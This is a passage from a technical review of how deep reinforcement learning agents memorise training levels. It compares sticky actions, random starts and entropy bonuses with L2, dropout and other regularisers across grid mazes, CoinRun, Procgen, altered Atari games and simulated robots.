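| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

A thousand levels contain 4,000 diamonds, bombs and thunderbolts, and the network could average 2.0 only by storing the correct sign for most of them. At 10,000 levels the network began to run out of capacity but still scored far more than it could have by guessing.

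This test shows that a network can memorise levels when there is no rule to find, but not that it does so when there is one. The results for 10,000 normal levels suggest that it need not. The type of network also made a difference. The agents in the table used convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position and so suit a game in which a diamond is worth the same everywhere. Fully connected networks, which don't share filters across positions, also reached 2.1 in training on 1,000 normal levels but scored only 1.6 on new ones.

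Zhang and colleagues also tried larger convolutional networks. These memorised more, scoring 1.6 instead of 1.2 on the 10,000 levels with random signs, but they still scored 2.1 on new levels after training on 10,000 normal ones. Greater capacity to memorise therefore did not prevent generalisation when there were enough training levels. The evidence that agents memorise even when a rule exists comes from the small training sets, especially the drop from 2.1 to −0.1.

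### Random starts and sticky actions during training

All of these agents sampled their actions from the policy during training, and their training objective included an entropy bonus with a coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.05. They overfitted despite this randomness, but since there were no runs without the bonus, the experiment can't show whether they would have overfitted more without it.

Zhang and colleagues then added random starts in some runs, sticky actions with a stickiness of 0.25 in others, and both in the rest. In the basic mazes, random starts improved the test scores a little. Sticky actions and the combination gave very similar results. The agents could still fit training levels with random rewards almost perfectly.

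Results on the harder mazes were mixed. In the blocks mazes, the combination made it harder for agents to fit a large number of levels with random rewards, as a regulariser should. In the tunnel mazes, it didn't significantly change training scores. Test scores improved in these mazes too, but serious overfitting remained. Zhang and colleagues present these results as bar charts and don't give numbers for the improvement.

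The noise may have done so little because the levels have few states. In a basic level, the agent can be in at most 81 cells, and the diamonds, bomb and thunderbolt can each be present or already taken, which makes 16 combinations. Ten levels therefore contain at most about 13,000 states. The training runs lasted up to a billion steps, enough to visit each state more than 70,000 times if the visits were spread evenly. An agent that samples its actions will probably have seen most of these states without extra noise. Adding noise can help it reach the rest, but it still trains on the same ten levels.

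### Random starts and sticky actions as a test

If noise can detect overfitting, adding it should lower an overfitted agent's score on its training levels towards its score on new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had trained without noise and found that adding it often didn't have this effect. Agents trained on 10 basic levels did badly on new levels but kept high scores on their training levels with sticky actions, with random starts and with both. The same was true of agents trained on levels with random rewards.

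With enough training levels, the noisy scores matched the test scores, but only because the agents generalised. In the basic mazes 100 levels were enough, while the tunnel mazes required more than 1,000. Without a test set, a researcher could not tell whether an agent had seen enough levels.

Zhang and colleagues raised the stickiness as far as 0.99, using two versions of the method, but this didn't help either. In their default version, the environment repeats the action that the agent *requested* at the previous step. An agent that keeps requesting the same new action waits one step at most, so even a stickiness of 0.99 is little more than a constant one-step delay. In one such run, an agent trained on 10 levels still earned the maximum reward apart from a few small penalties. The maze looks much the same from one step to the next, so a move made one step late is usually still sensible.

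In the alternative version, the environment repeats the action it last *executed*, so an old action can persist for many steps. This version produces the geometric delays that Machado and colleagues describe, although their formula matches the default version more closely. At a stickiness of 0.99, every agent fails, because each episode begins with "stay" as the previous action and the environment keeps repeating it.

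Neither version distinguished the agents that generalised from those that didn't. Agents trained on 10 basic levels and agents trained on 10,000 followed almost the same score curve under sticky actions, although their scores on new levels differed by about two points.

The same stickiness disrupts the agent more in these mazes than on Atari. Each decision in the mazes lasts one step, so a stickiness of 0.25 overrides up to a quarter of the agent's moves. On Atari, frame skipping makes each decision last several frames, so the same setting almost never blocks an action completely.

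### The "soft" lookup table

Zhang and colleagues traced individual episodes to find out how overfitted agents coped with the noise. They describe an agent trained on 10 tunnel levels as having memorised a "soft" lookup table. An ordinary lookup table stores one response for each state. This one is soft because its responses still work when noise pushes the agent into states slightly off its usual route. The agent probably visited those states during training, since it sampled its actions, and a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs anyway.

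In one of its training mazes, this agent collected everything of value in about 30 steps. A stickiness of 0.25 repeatedly pushed it off course, but it corrected itself each time and finished in about 45 steps, losing only a few hundredths of a point. In an unfamiliar maze, it collected one nearby diamond and then wandered around the same corner until time ran out.

Zhang and colleagues exposed this agent's overfitting by starting it in a remote part of the same training maze, where it got stuck in a corner and kept walking into the walls until the episode ended. An agent trained on 10,000 levels reached the key easily from the same cell. Random starts may have failed to expose overfitting in the basic mazes because those are empty rooms, where an agent is always near a familiar state and has no corridors to get lost in.

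A different agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, passed both tests. In one of its levels, the bomb and the thunderbolt were valuable and the diamonds harmful. The agent collected the right objects both with sticky actions and from a distant start, though a repeated action pushed it into one diamond. It had learned from a thousand layouts how to find its way around a maze, which is a general skill, but because the rewards were random, it could only have memorised which objects to collect. Only a test on a new level can reveal this memorisation, because sticky actions and random starts leave the level unchanged.

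Sticky actions can also lower the better agent's score. In the maze where the agent trained on 10 levels finished only a few hundredths of a point below the maximum, the agent trained on 10,000 levels finished about a point below it because a repeated action pushed it into the bomb. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidents to affect all agents about equally, so average scores should still be comparable. They chose these episodes by hand as typical examples and based their conclusions on the average scores.

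### The Procgen objection

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) make a more general criticism in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate their own levels. They write that sticky actions "only superficially address the underlying problem", which they see as agents repeatedly encountering nearly identical states. Repeating a button press may shift the player's character by a few pixels, but the layout, enemies and background stay the same from one episode to the next.

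Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved the training score, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set contains easier levels that prepare the agent for harder ones.

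They also imitated the usual Atari setup by giving agents a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began at the first level and continued until the agent failed, rarely later than the twentieth. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The agents had memorised levels rather than an exact list of moves, since a PPO agent samples its actions during training and its moves differ from one episode to the next. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of memorisation in games with much simpler graphics.

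Neither experiment included sticky actions. The Procgen games are deterministic once a level has been generated, so the results show how badly agents generalise from few levels but don't measure how much sticky actions would have helped. The paper's objection to sticky actions is based on reasoning about how they work. Three of its four authors had earlier reported a more favourable result for injected randomness on CoinRun.

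### Altered Atari games

An Atari game normally comes as a single environment, so testing for transfer means changing the game. Some cartridges contain variants, called modes, which Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used as test environments in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. The DQN agents trained with a stickiness of 0.25, the default in the sticky-action standard that Machado and Bowling had helped to write.

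In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN scored 31.4 in the default mode after 50 million frames. When Farebrother and colleagues moved the trained agent to a mode with buses and heavier, faster traffic, the agent scored 0.2. An agent trained from scratch in that mode averaged 4.8, and repeating the single best action scored 5.0. In another mode, in which some vehicles change speed, the transferred agent scored 15.8 and an agent trained there scored 29.9. As the agent trained on the default game, its score in the modes with buses and faster traffic rose at first and then fell, which is the classic sign of overfitting.

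Faster traffic also makes the game harder, which could explain part of the drop. Simplified games avoid this problem. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presented a tool that changes a game while it runs by overwriting values in the console's memory, for example to stop the cars in Freeway. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used an enlarged version of the tool to compare agents with people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their 128 participants each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15.

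The table shows scores on the original game and then on the altered one, for five of the 15 games. IMPALA is a distributed algorithm that, like A3C, trains a policy directly.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
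| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. IMPALA coped best of the deep learning agents, but its advantage over random play still shrank by more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

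Some of these drops are weak evidence of memorisation. In Kangaroo, agents learn to earn points by punching monkeys instead of rescuing the baby kangaroo, so removing the monkeys removes their source of points. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO directly on the version without monkeys and coconuts, it scored 0 there as well, although it trained for only 10 million frames. The agent in the original game may never have discovered how to rescue the baby.

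Pong is a clearer case. In the 2024 experiments, PPO scored 18.1 when trained on the altered version, but an agent trained on the original scored −12.6 there. The computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position to work out where the ball is. Such a cue is called a *shortcut*, because it gives the right answer in training for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. Sticky actions don't discourage this shortcut, because they disturb the agent's paddle while the opponent's still follows the ball as reliably as before.

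### Whether the HackAtari agents trained with sticky actions

According to Blüml and colleagues, all their agents trained for 200 million frames with a stickiness of 0.25. This is certain only for the PPO agents, which they trained themselves. They downloaded the DQN, C51 and IMPALA agents, among others, already trained. The IMPALA agents came from CleanRL and needed the EnvPool library, which sets stickiness to 0 by default, so they may well have trained without sticky actions. Also, some agents that received simplified images trained for only 40 million frames, not 200 million.

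The PPO results show that sticky actions don't guarantee transfer. The agents trained with both sticky actions and an entropy bonus (coefficient 0.01), and still lost nearly all their points in Breakout when two objects changed colour. But the study didn't include matching agents trained without sticky actions, so it can't show whether those would have done even worse.

### The reply from the sticky-action standard

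Defenders of sticky actions can answer that Machado and colleagues meant the method to distinguish between "brittle, open-loop solutions and robust, closed-loop solutions", not to guarantee transfer. An agent with a soft lookup table is closed-loop, because it looks at the state and corrects its mistakes, so it should pass. Their article also introduced game modes as a separate feature, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling later used those modes, not sticky actions, to measure transfer. Zhang and colleagues accept that sticky actions work against the Brute and similar algorithms. The two groups therefore disagree more about which failure to call "overfitting" than about the facts.

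The reply fits the test that Machado and colleagues ran, in which only the Brute collapsed, but it fits some of their wording less well. They write that sticky actions discourage agents from "relying on memorization", and they contrast memorising a sequence with learning to make good decisions in a variety of situations. An agent trained on 10 mazes does neither, and testing it with sticky actions does not reveal this failure. A good score under sticky actions therefore does not support a claim of general skill.

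Memorising a level may also be harmless if the agent will never have to play another. Zhang and colleagues compare it to muscle memory, which lets people act quickly without attending to every detail but works badly when conditions change. They note that an experienced cyclist can need months to learn to ride a bicycle whose front wheel turns the opposite way from the handlebars. For agents that will face new situations, they recommend separate training and test levels even when the environment is random.

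The reply covers only the use of sticky actions as a test, not how well injected randomness works as a regulariser. Zhang and colleagues found that injected randomness brought some improvement on new levels, but they measured this in small grid mazes and did not compare it with weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

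## The view that randomness regularises better than methods from supervised learning

Unlike the maze experiments, Cobbe and colleagues' experiments on CoinRun compared four regularisers from supervised learning with two kinds of injected randomness. CoinRun has separate training and test levels, and both kinds of randomness raised the score on the test levels more than any of the regularisers did. This is the most direct evidence that injected randomness reduces overfitting to levels, but it comes from a single game, and the methods have ranked differently in other experiments.

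### CoinRun and its 500 training levels

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Touching a fixed or moving obstacle along the way kills the character. The episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin. Each level has a difficulty setting from 1 to 3, which affects its length, its height and the number of obstacles.

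Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps with two networks. Nature-CNN is the three-layer convolutional network used in DQN. IMPALA-CNN is a deeper network with residual blocks, which let a signal bypass some layers. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
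|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The comparison of regularisers used IMPALA-CNN and a fixed set of 500 levels. The baseline agent solved 99.2% of these levels and 80.3% of new ones, a generalisation gap of almost 19 points. With episodes averaging about 100 steps, the agent played each training level roughly 5,000 times. Agents that never saw the same level twice solved 98.3% of new ones, so a regulariser could improve on the baseline by about 18 points.

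### Four regularisers and two kinds of noise

Cobbe and colleagues varied the L2 penalty from 0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and found 10⁻⁴ the most effective. They also tried dropout probabilities of up to 0.25 and found that 0.1 worked best. Both methods noticeably narrowed the generalisation gap, L2 more than dropout. Both also slightly lowered the training score, according to a later summary in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

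Cobbe and colleagues augmented the data by covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles, a modified form of Cutout. For batch normalisation, they added a normalising layer after every convolutional layer. Each method clearly improved the score on new levels. An agent that combined augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 did slightly better than an agent with any one of them. Because the extra gain was small, they suspected that the three methods correct similar causes of poor generalisation.

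Cobbe and colleagues then added randomness, using epsilon-greedy action selection in some runs and raising PPO's entropy bonus above the baseline coefficient of 0.01 in others. The two methods improved generalisation by similar amounts, and each improved it more than any single regulariser had. The paper plots these scores but gives no exact figure for the advantage.

### How secure the ranking is

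Cobbe and colleagues trained the noisy agents for 512 million steps because noise slows learning. They trained the agents with dropout for just as long, but those with L2 for only 256 million steps. The extra steps could have helped the noisy agents by letting them finish learning, or hurt them by doubling their exposure to the same 500 levels. The claim that noise helps is safer than the claim that it beats L2, because the 512-million-step charts also show the baseline agent.

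The ranking also rests on few runs per setting (five for L2 and dropout, three for the other methods), and Cobbe and colleagues seem to have picked the best settings by their scores on the test levels. This inflates the scores of methods with a tunable strength, such as L2, dropout, epsilon-greedy and the entropy bonus, whereas they describe only one version each of augmentation and batch normalisation.

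Every agent in the comparison had some injected randomness, since even the baseline and the agents with L2 or dropout had an entropy bonus. The experiment therefore compared agents that had a regulariser and a little noise with agents that had a lot of noise. It can't show how well the regularisers would work without an entropy bonus.

Dropout and batch normalisation may have done worse than they should because they fit badly with PPO. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, suggested that the network's random or batch-dependent behaviour makes the policy that PPO updates differ from the one that collected the data. Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026), in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, worked out the consequences. PPO decides how far to change an action's probability from the ratio

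r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

and removes the incentive to move this ratio beyond a limit, commonly 20% either way. Suppose the full network gave "jump" a probability of 0.5 when the agent collected its data. If the network gives 0.6 during the update, because dropout has silenced some of its units, the ratio is already 1.2 before the agent has learned anything, and PPO stops reinforcing a good jump. If it gives 0.4, PPO can raise the probability to 0.6, an increase of 50% instead of 20%.

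Mohamad and colleagues trained agents on 500 easy levels of each of six Procgen games, the successors to CoinRun. Agents with ordinary dropout generally did worse than agents without it and were less stable. The researchers then switched dropout off for part of each update, so that the policy being trained matched the one collecting data. With this correction, dropout agents outperformed the baseline on training and new levels. Batch normalisation also had trouble on CoinRun, and the same correction helped. A fairer test might therefore have ranked dropout and batch normalisation higher. L2 works the same way in training and use, so this mismatch can't explain why noise beat it.

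Cobbe and colleagues had little success in combining either kind of noise with the other regularisers, and did not know why. In their announcement of CoinRun, they listed effective combinations as a question for future research. One possible reason is that the methods overlap, so L2 has little left to correct once the agent trains with noise. Another is that each method slows learning, and an agent with several of them may not finish learning in the time available. Combinations without noise in the actions can also fail. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, found that adding dropout to weight decay and augmentation on CoinRun lowered the score on new levels.

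Even the best noise setting is only a substitute for more training levels when more are available. With 4,000 training levels instead of 500, the baseline agent solved 95.9% of new levels, a gain of almost 16 percentage points without extra regularisation or training steps. With 500 levels, replacing Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN raised the success rate on new levels by almost 10 points. Extra levels take almost no effort to produce in a game that generates them. Noise is more useful when the supply of levels is fixed, as in a commercial game or a laboratory with only a few test tracks.

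Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect to vary substantially between environments and to be smaller where the dynamics are already very random. CoinRun is a favourable case for added randomness because the same actions in the same level always have the same result.

### Why the mazes and CoinRun gave different verdicts

Zhang and colleagues concluded that noise often fails to prevent overfitting, while Cobbe and colleagues concluded that it is the best regulariser they tried. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, because noise improved the score on new levels in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues emphasised that agents could still memorise their training levels and that serious overfitting remained. Cobbe and colleagues didn't measure memorisation separately, and they don't claim that noise closed the gap. For example, noise could raise an agent's score on new levels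 from 80% to 85% while the agent still solves 99% of its training levels, partly from memory.

The two groups also added different kinds of noise to different baselines. The maze experiments tested sticky actions and random starts, while the CoinRun experiments tested random actions and a larger entropy bonus. The maze agents already had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of up to 0.05, five times that of the CoinRun baseline. Some of the randomness tested as a treatment on CoinRun was therefore already in the maze baseline, so any benefit from it could not show up as an improvement there.

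The training sets also differed in size. Zhang and colleagues saw the most severe overfitting with 10 levels, and an agent has little chance of learning a general rule from so few, however much noise it experiences. With 500 levels, the CoinRun baseline already solved four in five new levels, so noise only had to strengthen a rule the agent had partly learned. CoinRun levels also contain many more distinct situations than a nine-by-nine room, since the character's position and speed and the moving obstacles all vary.

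Cobbe and colleagues built their own maze game, RandomMazes, which they could have used to test whether mazes as such were the reason. The agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and has to find the goal in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells. It needs memory to explore well, so the researchers added an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of them and 68.1% of new ones. The gap was still almost 12 percentage points with 16,000 training mazes, but fell to about one point with 64,000.

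Cobbe and colleagues' third game, CoinRun-Platforms, has larger levels with several coins scattered across them. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. They used the second and third games only to measure overfitting and reported no runs with extra noise, so the favourable ranking applies only to CoinRun.

### L2 and dropout on Atari game modes

Farebrother and colleagues tested supervised regularisers on agents that already trained with injected randomness. Their DQN agents trained with sticky actions and kept taking random actions 1% of the time. To reduce overfitting to each game's default mode, the researchers added both L2 regularisation (with a weight of 10⁻⁴) and dropout (5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the next layer).

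Scores rose in seven of the nine altered versions and fell in the other two. The table shows six of them and, for comparison, the score from repeating the single best action.

| Game and change | Without L2 and dropout | With L2 and dropout | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, buses and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 75.8 |
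| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 174.6 |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. In the Freeway mode with buses, the regularised agent scored 29 times as much as the unregularised one but hardly more than an agent that always presses the same button. Farebrother and colleagues observed that strong dropout can make an agent favour one action regardless of the state, and a milder form of this effect might explain the result. It can't explain the gain in the mode with vehicles that change speed, where the regularised agent scored almost three times as much as the best single action. On Space Invaders with moving shields, results varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 221 points.

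Farebrother and colleagues also chose the strength of L2 and dropout using scores from two of Freeway's altered modes, which makes the Freeway results somewhat optimistic. Regularisation also lowered some scores. After 50 million frames, the regularised agents scored 34.1 instead of 72.5 on the default version of Breakout, and 6,506 instead of 9,034 on Hero.

Regularisation helped most clearly when agents continued training in an altered mode for another 50 million frames. In the Freeway mode with buses, agents that started from a regularised network scored 25.4 points, compared with 22.5 for those that started from an unregularised one and 7.5 for agents trained from scratch in that mode for 100 million frames. On Hero, agents scored 4,105 points when they started from the regularised network and 497 from the unregularised one, though agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames scored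 5,027. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps mainly by producing features the agent can adapt, and less by producing a policy that works immediately in new modes.

These results show that supervised regularisers can still help when agents train with sticky actions and a little random exploration. They don't rank noise against L2, because every agent had the same noise. On CoinRun, however, combining noise with regularisation brought little benefit. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Sticky actions rarely block a decision on Atari, while the random actions on CoinRun were strong enough to slow learning. The algorithm may also matter. DQN learns from stored data collected by older policies, so by Liu and colleagues' argument, it should suffer less than PPO when dropout changes the policy during an update.

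### L2 against an entropy bonus in continuous control

Liu and colleagues compared six regularisers on nine simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the forces on their joints. The robots ranged from a one-legged hopper to humanoids that have to walk or stand up. The researchers trained policies with PPO, A2C, TRPO and SAC. A2C is a synchronous relative of A3C, TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that limits each policy change more strictly, and SAC is an off-policy algorithm that already includes entropy in its reward.

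A regulariser counted as an improvement if its mean score over five runs, minus one standard deviation, exceeded both the baseline's mean and a minimum score for the task. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method met this standard, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Algorithm | L2 | Entropy bonus | Dropout | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
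| TRPO | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | not applicable | 0 of 9 |
| PPO | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| SAC | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 19 of 36 | 16 of 36 | 9 of 27 | 5 of 36 |

Overall, L2 led the entropy bonus by only three cases, and with A2C the entropy bonus did better. With PPO, the algorithm used on CoinRun, L2 led by more, contrary to the CoinRun result. L2's lead also grew when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison under five randomly chosen sets of training parameters. When they set the strength well, neither L2 nor the entropy bonus made any task clearly worse. Batch normalisation made results clearly worse in two thirds of cases, almost all of them with the three algorithms that learn only from fresh data.

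The table's PPO results on one humanoid task show that a more random policy isn't enough by itself. A continuous policy can have negative entropy, but a higher value still means more spread.

| Method | Return | Policy entropy | Size of the policy network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 3,485 | −10.3 | 30.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 3,805 | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| L2 | 8,148 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The entropy bonus made the policy much more random but improved the return by only 9%. L2 regularisation more than doubled the return and also produced the highest entropy, even though its objective didn't reward entropy. Liu and colleagues suggest that small weights make the network less prone to overfitting and easier to optimise. High entropy can therefore result from better training, and a correlation between entropy and return doesn't show that entropy raised the return.

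In the experiments, adding an entropy bonus to agents that already had certain other regularisers made no significant difference. Similarly, the gains from noise and from regularisers were not additive on CoinRun. Data augmentation, by contrast, did not help the baseline humanoid agent but raised the L2-regularised agent's return to 9,006.

Liu and colleagues tested every agent in the environment where it had trained. Their results concern how well agents generalise between states of one task, and also whether they learn the task at all, since the PPO humanoid did not reach a reasonable solution without regularisation. So L2 can be the better choice for training a robot in one simulator, while noise is better for transfer to new CoinRun levels.

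*Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that some entropy bonus can help PPO on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, but that larger values make performance markedly worse. The ranking of entropy bonuses against other methods may therefore change with the coefficient.

### Newer regularisers on Procgen

Since then, researchers have proposed further regularisers on Procgen, but have usually compared them with ordinary PPO rather than a noisier version of it. *Representation Convergence* (2025) trains two agents side by side and adds a penalty when their policies differ. Each agent collects its own experience, so the two are less likely to agree on a response that depends on an accident of one agent's training. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler policy networks.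 In agents trained on 500 hard levels, this raised the final score on new levels in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot and sped up learning in Jumper. Both papers support regularising the network, but neither shows whether a larger entropy bonus would have done as well.

Batch normalisation has had mixed results across games. Mohamad and colleagues contrast its success on CoinRun with an experiment on a version of the dungeon game Rogue. There it did worse than no normalisation, while a related method, layer normalisation, did better. Layer normalisation rescales each example by its own statistics, so it doesn't depend on the batch. It was also among the most effective methods that Juliani and Ash (2024) tested on CoinRun with changing training levels in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Plasticity loss, a different problem from overfitting, is a network's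 gradual loss of its ability to learn. Another of their best methods periodically shrinks the weights and adds a little random noise to them, which combines the idea of weight decay with injected randomness.

Regularisers that work for small networks may also fail for large ones. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that weight decay, dropout and normalisation layers are often not enough as models grow, because larger models and more computation can make overfitting worse. The CoinRun ranking comes from networks that are small by current standards, and Cobbe and colleagues checked only that results looked similar with other architectures of that period.

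Comparisons that include high-entropy agents also depend on how the experimenter picks actions during the test. A PPO agent can sample from its policy, as it does in training, or always take the most probable action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained agents both ways on eight Procgen games, after a short training run of 8 million steps on 200 levels. On new CoinRun levels, they averaged 5.72 points with sampled actions and 3.57 with the most probable ones, while an agent that moved at random scored 3.28. The difference was larger in Miner, where the agents averaged 5.93 with sampled actions and 0.60 with the most probable ones, and random play scored 1.17. Fruitbot agents, however, did better with the most probable action.

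The CoinRun difference of 2.15 points, on a scale where 10 means solving every level, is larger than the gain from increasing the training set from 500 to 4,000 levels in the original experiment. Keshari's agents had trained only briefly and their policies were still very random, so the difference would probably be smaller for agents trained to convergence. But a large entropy bonus keeps a policy random, so the choice between sampling actions and taking the most probable one matters most for the agents that Cobbe and colleagues ranked highest. Keshari found that all 11 of the Procgen codebases that test on new levels sample the actions of such agents, nine of them without an explicit setting at evaluation. Repeating the CoinRun comparison with the most probable actions could produce a different ranking from the same trained networks.

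## The view that randomness from outside the environment harms learning

Hausknecht and Stone recommended adding repeated actions to Atari games, but they wrote that forced randomness from outside the environment "will necessarily degrade the performance of a learning agent". They gave no proof. A short argument establishes part of the claim, but not that the harm is inevitable. Later researchers found more specific ways in which noise can harm training, mostly by studying noise inside the network.

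### The best achievable return

Suppose a wrapper replaces the agent's action with a uniformly random one with probability ε. If the agent requests action a with probability π(a|s), the game receives action a with probability

π′(a|s) = (1 − ε)π(a|s) + ε/|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. An agent in the original game can follow π′ by making the same random draws itself. It then passes through the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same expected return. Any return that is possible with the noise is therefore possible without it:

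best return with noise ≤ best return without noise.

In a proof about exploration in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) move the random draws from the agent into the environment. The best return in the new environment equals the best that an agent could get in the original one if it had to give every action a probability of at least ε/|A|. This restriction usually lowers the best achievable return, because a good policy would never take some of the actions, but it does not in a game where wrong moves do no harm.

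The argument also applies to sticky actions, except that the agent in the original game has to remember the last executed action to imitate the wrapper. It does not apply to random starts, which can raise the average return by starting some episodes closer to the goal, although they don't change the best return from any particular state.

### Why a learner can still gain from noise

The proof compares the best possible policies, but a learning agent rarely finds the best one. Its score is

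score = best achievable return − shortfall,

where the shortfall is what the agent loses by learning an imperfect policy. Action noise can't raise the best achievable return, but it can reduce the shortfall. If it lowers the best return from 100 to 95 and the shortfall from 40 to 20, the score rises from 60 to 75.

An agent that learns with no randomness at all can fall far short of the best policy. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with a deterministic policy sees the result of only one action in each state, so it can't compare that action with others. One remedy is to start episodes from random states with random first actions. In their blackjack example, they choose the dealer's card, the player's total and whether the player has a usable ace at random with equal probability, although these would not be equally likely in a real game. With these artificial starts, a simple algorithm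 finds the optimal strategy. Hausknecht and Stone were presumably thinking of noise imposed on an agent that already explores, but whether such an agent explores enough has to be tested by experiment.

The inequality also applies only to the environment, or the set of levels, in which the agent trains. A policy that has memorised 500 levels may earn the highest possible return on them and still fail on new ones. Learning under noise may slightly lower the return on the 500 levels but raise it on new ones, and the CoinRun agents with random actions did earn more on new levels.

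### Dopamine's runs with and without sticky actions

*Dopamine* directly tests whether such randomness "necessarily" harms learning, because its runs with and without sticky actions differed in no other setting. Sticky actions typically lowered scores, as Hausknecht and Stone would have predicted, but they seemed to raise Rainbow's score on Space Invaders. DQN also scored slightly higher with sticky actions on two of Machado and colleagues' five games. These gains are small or lack a statistical test, so they are weak evidence that sticky actions help, but they do suggest that sticky actions don't always harm learning.

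Dopamine's developers don't explain Rainbow's gain. Their version of Rainbow leaves out noisy networks, which explore by adding learned noise to the network's weights, and its rate of random actions falls to 1% early in training. So sticky actions may have added some useful exploration.

The lower scores are also hard to interpret because the developers tested each agent in the version of the game it had trained on, and the sticky version is harder. An agent trained with sticky actions may score lower because it learned a worse policy, or because the same policy earns less when the controls respond late. Agents trained without sticky actions may also have earned some of their points by exploiting the game's determinism. Testing every agent in both versions would help separate these explanations.

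The harm may differ between algorithms too. The developers compared four algorithms under their originally published settings and under Dopamine's defaults, which include sticky actions. Two of the four, C51 and IQN, are successors to DQN that estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. On Seaquest with the published settings, C51 led by a wide margin and Rainbow beat IQN. With the defaults, IQN led from early in training. The developers attribute the change in the size of the scores mostly to sticky actions. However, the defaults also changed other settings, such as whether an episode ends when the player loses a life, and any of these could have altered the ranking.

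### Whether a wrapper is part of the environment

Hausknecht and Stone's claim depends on which randomness counts as part of the environment, and other researchers classify it differently. Hausknecht and Stone would count epsilon-greedy action selection as forced randomness, whereas Cobbe and colleagues assign it to the environment. One of Cobbe and colleagues' figure captions also lists the entropy bonus as a way of introducing randomness into the environment, although their main text assigns it to the policy.

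An agent that sees only its requested action and the next screen can't tell whether randomness comes from the game or from a wrapper around it. But the experimenter can remove the wrapper, so the strongest version of Hausknecht and Stone's claim is that injected noise can make an agent solve a different problem from the intended one.

### The detour around a cliff

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a row of twelve cells and has to reach the right end. A pit lies directly below the ten middle cells, and a second row of open cells lies above the first. The direct route takes 11 moves, ten of them from cells next to the pit. A detour through the upper row takes 13. Reaching the right end earns a reward of 1, and falling into the pit ends the episode with no reward. The discount factor is 0.99.

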